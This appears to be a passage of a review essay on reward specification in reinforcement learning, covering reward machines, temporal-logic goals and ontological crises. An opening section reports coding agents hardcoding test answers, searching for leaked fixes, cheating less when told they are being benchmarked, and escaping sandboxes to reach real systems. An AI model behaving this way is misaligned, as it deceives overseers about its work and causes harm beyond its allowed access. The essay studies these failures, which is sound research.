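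Tests sometimes also contradict the problem statement by accident. *EvilGenie* (2025) compares ordinary programming problems with ambiguous ones, whose tests reject some solutions that fit the problem as written. Three commercial coding agents wrote the expected answers directly into their programs on 22% to 44% of the ambiguous problems and on about 2% or less of the ordinary ones. Writing tests more carefully should therefore prevent much of this cheating.

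Even correct tests leave things out. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, but not a second set that combined the features, as the written task said users would. Every model tried passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden pass rates was much larger for bigger programs. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code, although program size predicted the gap only loosely. In the worst cases, an agent passed every visible test and none of the hidden ones. One agent that was supposed to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines of code that looked up the test inputs in a table.

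Some of this gap must come from ordinary bugs rather than cheating, since an agent may honestly try to connect two features and fail. The reward is wrong in either case, because it gives full marks to software that does not work. The designers knew that users would combine the features, but a program with 20 features has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and nobody had written a visible test for each. This is what Marklund and colleagues call specification uncertainty.

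Another failure did involve a fact the developers were missing. Developers often build training tasks by restoring a project to its state before a bug was fixed. If they do this imperfectly, a copy of the fix stays in the project's records, and an agent can find it instead of working it out. The developers could have checked for leftover fixes, and newer versions of these tasks remove them.

Gui tested what happens after this repair, using 20 difficult tasks in a sealed environment that contained no answers to find. Eight models from Chinese developers each searched for answers on at least some tasks, and at least one of them did so on 18 of the 20. Claude Opus 4.8 did nothing that Gui considered cheating. Gui thinks the models learned this habit in earlier environments that did leak answers. The experiment did not test this directly, and the selection of tasks probably raised the rates of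 searching. If Gui is right, correcting an environment does not correct the agents already trained in it. Instructions can also help. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) reports that telling three open-weight models to write original solutions sharply reduced such shortcuts, but concludes that this cannot replace proper isolation.

Rates of cheating vary widely across models and task sets. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploits in 13.9% of runs with DeepSeek-R1-Zero and in none with Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives tentative figures for the newest models on tasks designed to tempt agents into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. A report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) found the latest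 OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat.

These lower rates may understate how often the models cheat in ordinary use, because a model may behave better when it believes it is being tested. On one task where Fable 5.2 often cheated, peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

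### Isolation that did not exist

Designers often rely on a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment, to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside. In August 2026 the evaluation group METR published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned channel. The assumption that the sandboxes isolated the agents from one another was false.

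Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The instructions described an offline simulation, but a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet.

A score that counts only success at the task may be good enough in a sealed simulation, where there is nothing else to damage. If the simulation is not sealed, the same score gives no weight to the outside systems the agent can reach. The designers lacked a fact about the environment's structure, namely which routes connected the agent to the rest of the world. Carelessness explains much of the second case, because somebody could have checked the internet connection in advance. But the check was obvious only to someone who doubted the isolation. Finding failures afterwards was not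 simple either. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

### Patches and new failures

Designers could usually do something about a failure once they noticed it. Pan and colleagues mention an earlier hide-and-seek experiment in which the hiders learned to run away endlessly when there was no penalty for leaving the play area. Adding a penalty is a simple patch, as is using a test file that the agent cannot edit, and neither requires a complete description of the environment. On this evidence, writing a good reward is difficult and consists largely of finding and correcting mistakes.

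However, a patch generally blocks only the exploit that someone has already seen. Agents that could no longer edit tests could still write special-case code to pass them. When Gui's models found no answer in a project's records, they searched the rest of the machine. The speed reward worked until Pan and colleagues trained a larger network. A designer learns from each round of exploration which facts matter for the agent that explored, but a more capable agent may reach parts of the environment where other facts matter. One would expect this pattern from the circularity argument.

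More capable agents do not always exploit their rewards more, though. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on software projects, but Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps for stronger models, and *EvilGenie* found that cheating by Anthropic's reasoning models declined over time. One possible reason is that the agents in Pan's simulators could learn the goal only from a numerical reward, whereas a language model can also use a description of the task to work out what the designer meant. If so, the lower rates are due more to better agents than to better rewards.

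The recorded cases are a biased sample, because they are all failures that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting. They cannot be used to estimate what share of all rewards go wrong. Nobody proved in any of these cases that a perfect reward was impossible, and in the grid with food and water, a perfect reward was available to every participant from the start.

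## Can an exactly known goal be turned into a reward when the transition probabilities are unknown?

Most of the designers in these cases lacked several things at once, such as a complete written goal and a full list of what the agent could reach. To isolate the effect of not knowing the environment, suppose that a designer knows the exact goal and every state and action, and can tell whether any given state meets the goal, but doesn't know the transition probabilities. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the standard setting of the field. The learning algorithm starts with the list of states and actions, and learns about the probabilities only by trying actions in a simulator or in the real system.

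This setting tests premise 3 of the circularity argument by itself. If nobody can write a perfect reward here, not knowing the probabilities is enough to make the task impossible. Otherwise, any impossibility must come from something else the designer does not know.

Some goals can be turned into a reward even when the transition probabilities are unknown. A designer who values each warm step, and discounts later steps by a fixed factor, already has a reward function, and it was right under both wirings of the heated room. The task is harder when the goal is a condition on the whole history, such as "reach the station at some point" or "never enter the kitchen", because the designer has to translate that condition into rewards for single steps.

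### Bonuses that cancel out

The oldest result on this subject concerns what a designer can safely add to a reward that is already correct. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, gives the example of a bicycle on a short road. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 on each round trip, and without discounting it does best by going back and forth forever. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm met the same problem in a more complicated bicycle task. They rewarded driving towards the goal without punishing driving away from it, and their agent rode in circles around the starting point.

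Ng, Harada and Russell's solution, potential-based shaping, gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. If the potential rises by 3 with each place along the road, a move forward gains 3 and a move back loses 3. A round trip then costs 2, as it did before the designer added anything.

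To see why this works in general, add up the discounted bonuses over a whole history that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second. Every later potential cancels in the same way, so in an endless history only −Φ(s₀) remains. (If the task can end, the designer gives the final state a potential of 0.) The agent starts in s₀ whatever it does, so the bonuses change every policy's total by the same amount and don't change how the policies rank. This holds whatever the transition probabilities are, because they determine which states come after s₀, and the terms for those states cancel.

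Knowing the probabilities still helps in choosing a good potential. In one of Klassen's examples, an agent crosses a grid where a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. A sensible potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of steps the trip will take. A wrong guess at the 0.8 may slow learning, but it doesn't change the best policy.

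The converse also holds. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) states that for any bonus not of this form, there is some combination of transition probabilities and original reward for which adding the bonus changes the best policy. The reason is easiest to see without discounting. If the bonuses around a loop of states add up to more than zero, the agent may do best to repeat the loop whenever the environment allows it. The points for targets in CoastRunners failed in this way because the boat could collect them again each time it circled the lagoon.

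Potential-based bonuses are therefore the only kind that a designer who knows nothing about the probabilities can add to any reward with complete confidence. But this assumes the designer already has a correct reward.

### Two routes to one station

Alur and colleagues ask whether the designer can get that first correct reward from the goal. They define an *optimality-preserving translation* as an algorithm that takes the states, actions, starting state and goal, and produces a reward. Every policy that maximises this reward must also maximise the probability of achieving the goal, whatever the transition probabilities are. The reward would then be perfect for every environment with these states and actions.

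The reward may depend on what the agent did earlier. A *reward machine* has a finite number of internal states, and each step the agent takes can move it from one to another. The reward for a step depends on both the step and the machine's internal state. For example, two internal states are enough to record whether the agent has ever visited the station.

Even with this help, Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward captures the goal "eventually reach the station" for all transition probabilities. As a simplified example, suppose a robot has to reach a station and the designer does not mind when it arrives. Route A crosses an old bridge, where the robot either arrives on its first step, with probability 0.8, or falls and never arrives. Route B goes through a gate that opens with probability q on each step, and the robot keeps trying until it gets through.

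If q is greater than 0, however small, the gate eventually opens with probability 1, so route B is better. If q is 0, the gate never opens, and the robot should take the bridge.

The obvious reward is 1 on arrival. With a discount factor of 0.9, route A is worth 0.8. Route B is worth q for arriving on the first step, plus 0.9 × (1 − q) × q for arriving on the second, and so on, which comes to

q / (1 − 0.9(1 − q)).

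For q = 0.5 this is about 0.91, and the reward favours the right route. For q = 0.2 it is about 0.71, and the reward favours the bridge, where the robot has a one-in-five chance of never arriving. The reward is wrong when q is between 0 and about 0.286.

Raising the discount factor shrinks this range but does not eliminate it. The range also depends on how good the bridge is. The table gives the value of q below which the reward leads to the wrong route.

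| Discount factor | Bridge succeeds with probability 0.8 | Bridge succeeds with probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.286 | 0.908 |
| 0.99 | 0.038 | 0.497 |
| 0.999 | 0.004 | 0.090 |

The designer might instead try a large bonus for choosing the gate. But if the gate turned out to be locked, the robot would wait there forever.

No other discounted reward works for every q either. To be right when q is 0, a reward must rank the bridge strictly above the gate. If q is then raised very slightly above 0, a robot waiting at the gate will almost certainly go through the same states for a long time as it would at a locked gate, and so collect the same rewards. By the time the gate opens, discounting has made the remaining rewards almost worthless. The total for the gate therefore changes only slightly, and the bridge still ranks higher, although the gate is now the better choice. Adding memory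 does not help, because nothing distinguishes the two cases until the gate opens. Alur and colleagues' proof uses the same idea with slightly different routes.

The proof assumes that rewards stay within fixed limits. If the robot received 1/0.9 for arriving one step late, 1/0.9² for arriving two steps late and so on, the increases would cancel the discount, and the expected total would equal the probability of arriving. But these rewards grow without limit, and a reward machine with finitely many internal states cannot produce them.

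A designer who knows something about the probabilities has an easier remedy. If q is either 0 or at least 0.01, and the bridge succeeds with probability 0.8, a discount factor of 0.998 always leads to the right choice. Alur and colleagues describe earlier methods that extend this approach to every goal in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for combining conditions with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Each method has a parameter, such as a discount factor, and gives the right policies once the parameter is high enough. How high it must be depends on the transition probabilities, so in practice people choose a large default value and hope that it is enough. The circularity argument is therefore partly right about discounted rewards, although the designer needs only a rough limit on the probabilities rather than their exact values.

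### Averaging over an endless run

Discounting causes trouble because the discounted total changes smoothly as q rises from 0, while the right route changes abruptly. The *limit average*, which is the average reward per step over a run that never ends, avoids this problem.

Suppose a reward machine gives 0 on every step until the robot reaches the station and 1 on every step afterwards. A robot that arrives after 1,000 steps has an average of 0.999 over its first million steps, and the average keeps rising towards 1. A robot that never arrives has an average of 0. The delay doesn't affect the long-run average, so the expected long-run average equals the probability of ever arriving. It is 0.8 for the bridge. For the gate, it is 1 for every q above 0 and 0 if q is 0, the same abrupt change as in the goal itself.

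The designer can write this machine without knowing anything about q. Alur and colleagues prove that the method works for every goal of reaching something and, with the 0s and 1s exchanged, for every goal of avoiding something. A designer can therefore specify a perfect reward for these goals without knowing the transition probabilities.

Goals that involve endless repetition are harder to turn into a reward. Suppose a robot has to keep returning to its charger forever, and the designer gives it a reward of 1 for each step at the charger. One plan has a 0.99 probability of getting the robot to a place where it can stay at the charger permanently, but otherwise the robot breaks down. This plan's average reward is 0.99. A second plan takes the robot to the charger on every thousandth step and is certain to achieve the goal, but its average reward is only 0.001.

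Changing the numbers does not solve this. Alur and colleagues consider machines that receive only a label for each state, such as "at the charger" or "not at the charger", and prove that for this goal every such machine fails in some environment. The machine must give constant charging a higher average reward than no charging, because only the first achieves the goal. But since the machine has finitely many internal states, it enters a cycle during a long enough gap between visits, and then gives the same average as if the visits had stopped. If visits are rare enough, the average over the whole run is almost as low as for no charging. A plan that charges constantly but has a small chance of breaking down then earns more than one that charges rarely but is certain to achieve the goal.

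This result covers only rewards written without reference to the environment's particular states. Alur and colleagues left open whether a designer with the full list of states could do better.

### A reward that keeps a record

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) answered this question for ω-regular goals in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*. These goals are the conditions on endless histories that a machine with finitely many states can check, and they include all goals in linear temporal logic and some others.

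They first show that the reward needs a memory. A car has to visit a petrol station exactly once. At each step on the road it can either drive on or go to the station, from which it returns to the road, and the result of every action is certain. A car that succeeds visits the station once and then drives on for ever, so its average reward equals the reward for a step of driving on. A car that never visits the station has the same average, so without a memory, any reward that makes success optimal makes this failure optimal too. Nothing in the environment is unknown, so this counterexample is not evidence for or against the circularity argument. The reward fails only because it cannot depend on whether the car has already been to the station.

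A second counterexample does depend on unknown probabilities. In one version, a robot can go left or right, and its goal is again to reach a charger infinitely often. Going left usually takes it to a charger where it can stay for good, but sometimes causes a breakdown. Going right usually leaves it where it is, but occasionally takes it to a second charger and back. If going left never fails and going right never leads anywhere, a correct reward has to give more for a step at the first charger than for a step of waiting. But if going left fails very rarely and going right succeeds very rarely, going left still has the higher average reward, although only going right is certain to achieve the goal. A designer who knew the probabilities could correct for this by giving a large enough reward for each visit to the second charger, but no single reward is large enough for all possible probabilities.

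A memory also solves this problem, because it matters only whether the trip to the second charger is possible, and the designer does not need to know its probability. If the trip has any chance of happening, a robot that keeps going right will make it infinitely often. The reward machine can detect that the trip is possible as soon as the robot makes it once.

Le and colleagues therefore build a machine that records every transition the agent has made and tracks progress towards the goal, for instance whether the car has visited the petrol station never, once or more than once. At each step, the machine works out which "good loops" would exist if the recorded transitions were the only possible ones. A good loop is a set of situations, each with an assigned action, such that an agent taking those actions will cycle through the situations forever and thereby achieve the goal. The machine gives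 a reward of 1 whenever the agent is in a good loop and has kept to its assigned actions, and 0 otherwise. If the agent departs from those actions, the rewards stop until it makes a transition not yet recorded.

In the version with chargers, the robot earns nothing for going right until it has been to the second charger and back. After that the record contains a good loop, and the robot earns 1 on every step of going right, including the many steps on which it does not move. Its average reward approaches 1, however rare the trips are. If the trips are impossible, the record never contains this loop, and the robot earns nothing for going right.

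Giving the reward only for the assigned actions prevents another mistake. Suppose the robot could also switch itself off for a step in a place that belongs to a good loop. If being in that place were enough to earn the reward, the robot could stay there switched off forever and get a perfect average reward without charging.

In the petrol station example, the car earns no reward at first. Once it has visited the station and driven on for one step, the record contains a good loop, and the car earns 1 for every further step it drives without returning. If it returns to the station, it can no longer meet the goal of visiting exactly once, so it earns 0 from then on.

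The record may be misleading for a while. Suppose the goal is to stay in a room for ever, and each press of a button has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening a trapdoor. Until the trapdoor opens, the record shows a loop that never leaves the room, and the robot earns 1 for each press. But a robot that keeps pressing will eventually fall through, after about 1,000 presses on average, and then earn 0 for ever. The mistaken rewards therefore add nothing to its average reward over an endless run.

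The general proof has two halves. The first shows that no policy's average reward is higher than its probability of achieving the goal, because an agent that stays in a false loop will, with probability 1, discover the way out. The second shows that for every policy there is another whose average reward is at least the first policy's probability of success. The new policy copies the old one until the agent reaches a loop that really is good, and then takes the assigned actions. Together these imply that a policy with the highest average reward also has the highest probability of success, and that a policy whose average reward is within some small distance of the maximum has a probability of success at least that close to the best possible.

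This removes the circularity for the transition probabilities. The right behaviour still depends on facts about the environment that the designer does not know, but the designer can write the reward without them, because the reward can be a rule for responding to whatever the agent discovers. Le and colleagues' machine is complete before the agent takes its first step, and only the contents of its memory change after that.

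### The price of the record

The machine is very large because it needs a different internal state for every set of transitions the agent might have made, and each additional transition doubles the number of sets. The petrol station has two places, two actions and three stages of progress, which allow 24 conceivable transitions. There are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, possible records of which ones have occurred, though the car would never produce most of them. A computer needs only 24 bits to store the current record, so the machine is easy to run. Its size is a problem mainly for learning, because a standard algorithm may have to treat each record as a separate situation. If the designer knows which transitions are possible and lacks only their probabilities, the record is unnecessary, and the machine needs only about as many internal states as the description of the goal.

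The translation also requires a finite list of states and actions, and an agent that can always observe the state it is in. A designer who doesn't know what the environment consists of cannot supply that list.

Finally, nobody can say in advance how long the agent will take to learn the best policy. Alur and colleagues show why with an example in which the goal is to stay in a safe state. The agent has two actions and doesn't know which is which. One always keeps it in the safe state, and the other has a tiny probability of taking it out. An agent that always uses the second action will eventually fail, while one that always uses the first never will. If the tiny probability is one in a million, an agent that tries the dangerous action 1,000 times has a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing go wrong. For any number of trials fixed in advance, the probability could be so small that the trials would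 probably not reveal the danger.

Most learning guarantees for discounted rewards are called *probably approximately correct*. They limit how many times the algorithm settles on a policy that is far from the best, and the limit depends only on the size of the problem and the accuracy and confidence required. Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have such a guarantee for safety goals. This applies however the designer expresses the goal, so choosing a different reward doesn't avoid the problem.

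Learning is still possible in the long run. Le and colleagues give an algorithm that solves a series of discounted problems. In round k, it uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k and finds a policy within 1/k of the best total, with a probability of failure of at most 1/k². These limits add up to about 1.64 over all rounds, so on average fewer than two rounds fail. With probability 1, every policy the algorithm produces after some round is exactly optimal.

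The robot with the two routes shows why the series succeeds where each single discount factor fails. For any q above 0, the discount factor eventually becomes high enough to rank the gate above the bridge. But the algorithm doesn't indicate when this happens, so a designer could have a perfect reward and an agent that already follows the best policy without being able to tell that the learning is over.

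The circularity argument is about writing the reward, and Le and colleagues' result settles that question under its assumptions. The remaining difficulty is in the agent's learning, and it may matter just as much to someone who has to decide when the agent is ready for use.

### When the designer knows the environment

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) seems at first to reach the opposite conclusion. In it, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind for an agent, Bob. She may describe the task as, for example, a list of acceptable policies. An algorithm then looks for a reward function without memory under which all the acceptable policies score equally well and every other policy scores worse.

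The algorithm takes the whole environment as input, including the transition probabilities and the discount factor. It uses them to calculate how often each policy would lead Bob to take each action in each state, with later occasions counting for less. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so requiring one policy to do better than another gives a linear inequality with the rewards as the unknowns. Linear programming, a standard technique for solving such inequalities, finds suitable rewards if there are any and otherwise shows that there are none. The algorithm only has to require that each acceptable policy does better than the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in a single state.

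Even with complete knowledge, Alice cannot express every task in this way. For example, she cannot express "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do. The reward would need to depend on what the agent did earlier, as with the petrol station.

Abel and colleagues' algorithm can also handle a finite list of environments with the same states and actions. It combines the inequalities from all of them and looks for a single reward that satisfies every one. Sometimes none exists, even though each environment has a suitable reward of its own. In their example, Bob should take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. In the first environment, action 1 keeps Bob in the same state and action 2 moves him to the other, so this behavior leads him to state 1 and keeps him there. In the second environment the effects are reversed, so the same behavior leads him to state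 2 and keeps him there. Alice would have to reward state 1 more in the first environment and state 2 more in the second.

Abel and colleagues conclude from this example that Alice cannot write a suitable reward until she knows exactly where Bob will be working. That conclusion is too strong, because the proof considers only rewards that depend on the state. If Alice can also reward actions, she can give 1 for action 1 in state 1 and for action 2 in state 2, which works in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar counterexamples exist for rewards on actions, but they don't present one.

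The task in their example is also a fixed list of policies, the same for both environments. A designer who wants the robot to reach the station could not use one list for both, because the acceptable route changes when q rises above 0. Writing the list requires knowledge of the environment that stating the goal as an outcome does not.

The method is most useful when the designer's uncertainty is limited. Suppose the gate either is locked or opens with probability 0.2 on each step, and the discount factor is 0.9. The designer can give a reward of 1 for arriving over the bridge and 2 for arriving through the gate. The bridge is then worth 0.8, and the gate is worth nothing if it is locked and about 1.43 if it is not, so the reward favours the right route in both cases without any memory. The same reward would favour the wrong route if the gate opened with probability 0.01, because the gate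 would then be worth only about 0.18. A designer with a short list of possible environments can often adjust the numbers to suit them all. The impossibility proofs depend on probabilities that may be arbitrarily close to 0.

### Changing the goal instead

Few designers are indifferent to delay. A robot that is certain to reach the station but takes a thousand years on average is useless. The designer could therefore change the goal so that delay counts against the robot.

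Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, study a version of temporal logic that uses a discount factor λ to give each history a score between 0 and 1. "Eventually reach the station" scores λⁿ if the robot arrives after n steps, and 0 if it never arrives. "Always stay in the room" scores 1 − λⁿ if the robot first leaves after n steps, and 1 if it never leaves. A goal that requires two conditions gets the lower of their scores.

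With λ = 0.9, the station goal ranks the two routes as the discounted reward did. The bridge still ranks higher when q is below about 0.286, but this is no longer an error, because under this goal a quick gamble can be better than a long wait.

If every part of the goal uses the same discount factor, a reward machine can give each history a discounted total equal to its score. The designer can write this machine without knowing the transition probabilities, because they affect only how likely each history is. If the parts use different discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory.

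In both cases the agent can learn with the usual kind of guarantee, because events in the distant future hardly affect the score. With λ = 0.99, everything that happens after about 460 steps can change the score by at most 0.01. The tiny probabilities that made safety goals so hard to learn also stop mattering much, because a failure that is probably millions of steps away barely lowers the score.

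The new goal can have consequences that the designer did not intend. Suppose a robot must always stay in a safe zone and also eventually reach a target outside it. In ordinary temporal logic, no policy can satisfy both conditions. In the discounted version, the robot can partly satisfy each. If λ is 0.99 and the target is just outside the zone, the best policy is to wait for about 69 steps and then leave, which scores about 0.5. The length of the wait is determined entirely by λ, and a designer who chose λ to make learning easier would probably not have thought about this effect.

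A simpler change is to add a deadline. Suppose the robot must reach the station within 100 steps. A reward machine can count the steps and give larger rewards for later arrivals to cancel the discount. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward rises from 1 for arriving on the first step to about 34,000 for arriving on the hundredth. The reward stops growing there, so the earlier objection to rewards that grow without limit does not apply. The expected discounted total equals the probability of arriving in time, whatever the transition probabilities are. With this deadline, the gate is the better route only if q is above about 0.016, and the reward leads to the right choice on either side of this value without the designer having to calculate it.

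Deadlines don't suit every goal, though. Alur and colleagues point out that in the usual temporal logic for finite histories, "again and again" and "from some point on, always" both mean that the condition holds at the last step. A robot that has to keep returning to its charger would then only need to be there when time runs out.

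## What if the designer does not know what the environment consists of?

Le and colleagues' reward machine works without the transition probabilities, but its designer must start from a complete list of states. Nobody has such a list for a house or a hospital. Designers write rewards in the words they have, and exploration may reveal something important that they have no word for yet, like the gas in the warm room. It may also reveal that a word in the reward refers to something that doesn't exist.

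### A corridor with an extra square

An agent's *ontology* is its model of what the world contains. If a designer defines a goal in one ontology and the agent later adopts a better one, the goal may have no clear meaning in the new model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. For example, a designer might define a room's temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then learns quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms.

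De Blanc's remedy is to translate each new state back into the old model and use the values the designer gave there. The translation may be uncertain, in which case the value of a new state s is an average:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U_old(o).

The sum runs over the old states o, and φ(o | s) is the probability that s translates to o. U is a *utility function*, which gives each state a value much as a reward does.

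In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

A program searches for two translations, one in each direction, that let either model be used in place of the other. Suppose the agent translates a square of the long corridor into the short one, predicts the effect of a step to the right there, and translates the result back. The answer should be as close as possible to what the five-square model predicts directly. The program makes the same comparison for steps to the left and for what the agent would see, then adjusts the translations to make the total mismatch small.

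The table's second column gives the best translation de Blanc found. The third column gives the resulting values for the original goal, and the fourth gives the values for a different goal, which is standing on the third square of the old corridor.

| New square | Old square | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
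| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over intact, and the agent goes to the right end. The other goal, which values the third square, is harder to carry over. In the short corridor, that square is both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the long corridor, these are different squares, the third and the fourth. The translation gives the fourth a higher value, which is wrong if the designer was counting from the left. The designer's intention can't be recovered from the old utility function, because it assigned a value to one square without including the reason.

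The method also involves choices that de Blanc does not claim to justify. For instance, the program gives equal weight to predicting movements and predicting sights. It also found several different solutions, and de Blanc kept the best from ten runs. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

Another limitation is that the formula cannot give a new state a lower value than the worst state the designer had already thought of, because every new value is an average of old ones. If the old model of the heated room contained only "warm", worth 1, and "cold", worth 0, a room full of gas cannot be worth less than 0. If the agent cannot detect the gas, the room will look and behave like a warm one, and the translation will probably give it a value of 1.

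De Blanc suggests that programmers could list a family of possible ontologies and translate the utility function into each before switching the agent on. The reward would then be complete in advance, but only for those ontologies.

### Rewarding what the agent sees

A designer can avoid having to translate the reward from one model of the environment to another by defining it in terms of the agent's observations. A camera produces the same image whether the agent explains it by atoms or by quantum fields, so a reward based on images keeps its meaning when the agent's explanation changes.

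The drawback is that the designer usually cares about the world that produced the image. In *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, Turner argued that perhaps no reward for single observations can secure the intended outcome if the agent plans far ahead and cannot see the whole world. A reply under the essay asserts that any reward that is a weighted sum of the camera's colour values, except the one that is always zero, would lead an ideal maximiser to disaster. Turner exempted methods in which people judge whole sequences of observations, since a sequence contains more evidence about what happened than one image does. Turner later disowned the essay on the grounds that trained agents need not pursue their reward, but this objection does not affect the maximisers considered here.

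Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, describes a thought experiment by Ring and Orseau in which an agent may have access to a "delusion box" that replaces its observations with any others it likes. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can earn 0.8 per step on average without the box. If it believes with probability p that the box exists, trying to use the box is worth at least p per step, because a working box gives a reward of 1 every time. Doing without it is worth at most 0.8p + (1 − p), so the box is the better choice once p exceeds about 0.83. Exploration makes matters worse here, because an agent that finds the box becomes surer that it exists.

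### Rewarding what the agent's model contains

In Hibbard's alternative, the agent first learns a model of the environment from its actions and observations, and then computes utility from the state of that model. Since the designer cannot know in advance what the model will look like, they write a description, and the agent looks for something in the model that fits it.

Hibbard's first example amounts to three lamps that go on and off in a pattern, with a 1% chance at each step that the pattern slips. The agent sees two of the lamps and gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses whether the third is on. It can also overwrite what it sees. The designer describes the third lamp only as "the one that is not observed". During a training period, the agent pursues a separate objective, learning the pattern. It then finds the third lamp in its model and starts to maximise its utility.

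This agent does not tamper with its observations. Its utility depends on the third lamp, so false observations would gain it nothing, and they would make it lose track of the pattern after the next slip. Hibbard notes that the incentive to keep observing accurately depends on the slips. In a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would have no further reason to look.

The designer has thus written the goal before exploration, which then determines what the goal refers to. Le and colleagues' solution is similar in that the designer completes the reward machine first and the agent fills its memory later. But their machine can always recognise a transition because it has the list of states, whereas Hibbard's description may fit two things in the learned model or none. If it fits none, the agent fails or keeps searching.

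The main question is therefore how much the designer must know beforehand, and Hibbard distinguishes three cases. A designer who knows the environment completely, as in chess, can define utility directly. One who knows part of it, as in the physical world, can supply descriptions such as a person's name, address and photographs. One who knows nothing about it cannot define a model-based utility function. Hibbard argues that a reward signal does not solve this last designer's problem, because anyone who trusts the signal already knows something important about the environment, that the signal indicates what the agent ought to do.

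Basing utility on states does not rule out self-deception either. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a state can include the agent's own tampering. If the designer defines the utility of a state as the reward the agent receives in it, the states with the most successful tampering get the highest utility. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warns that errors in the learned model also become errors in utility, and recommends that the agent recompute its utility function as its model improves.

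### The happiness of ghosts

Hibbard leaves open how the agent should match a description to its model. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that this matching is the main conceptual obstacle to alignment. People care about *latent variables*, which are things they infer from what they see and hear, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. They also care about how these things really are, so someone who wants a missing friend to be happy wants the friend to actually be happy, not just to believe it.

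But a latent variable is part of someone's model of the world, and that model may be wrong. Suppose a person wants ghosts to be happy, and there are no ghosts. An AI that adopts the person's model will predict the world badly. If it uses a better model, that model will not contain the ghosts the person cares about. Wentworth doubts that there is any general fact about what it would mean to satisfy this preference.

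Asking a person for their preferences does not avoid the difficulty. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some of the worlds contain a genocide, but few of the pictures show any sign of it. The person gives a low rank only to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, so the AI learns to prefer genocides that are not reported. The AI could instead ask the person to rank its possible actions, but people cannot foresee all the effects of an action, and they lack the concepts to judge some actions, as a premodern thinker would have with genetic engineering.

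Many words do refer to something, however, such as Wentworth's example, "tree". Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree helps to predict others, so even an alien with a very different model would probably notice the pattern. A commenter on Turner's essay is optimistic for a similar reason, because neural networks often learn concepts that people recognise. But the commenter admits that the match may be imperfect in borderline cases. For example, an agent meant to make as much diamond as possible might count only things with the typical shape of a diamond, and so never consider turning a planet into one.

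This matters more for a maximiser than for a person having a conversation, because the agent may look for cases where its concept differs from the designer's. Still, the ghosts are an extreme case. A designer who rewards warmth, clean floors or healthy patients can be fairly confident that these exist, even if their boundaries are unclear.

### When no experiment can help

Even if every word refers to something, the agent may be unable to find out how much reward it is getting. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example that can be restated with the heated room. The room starts lukewarm, which is worth ½. From then on, one button always makes the room warm, which is worth 1, and the other always makes it cold, which is worth 0. The agent knows all of this except which button is which. It has no thermometer, so it observes the same thing whatever it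 does.

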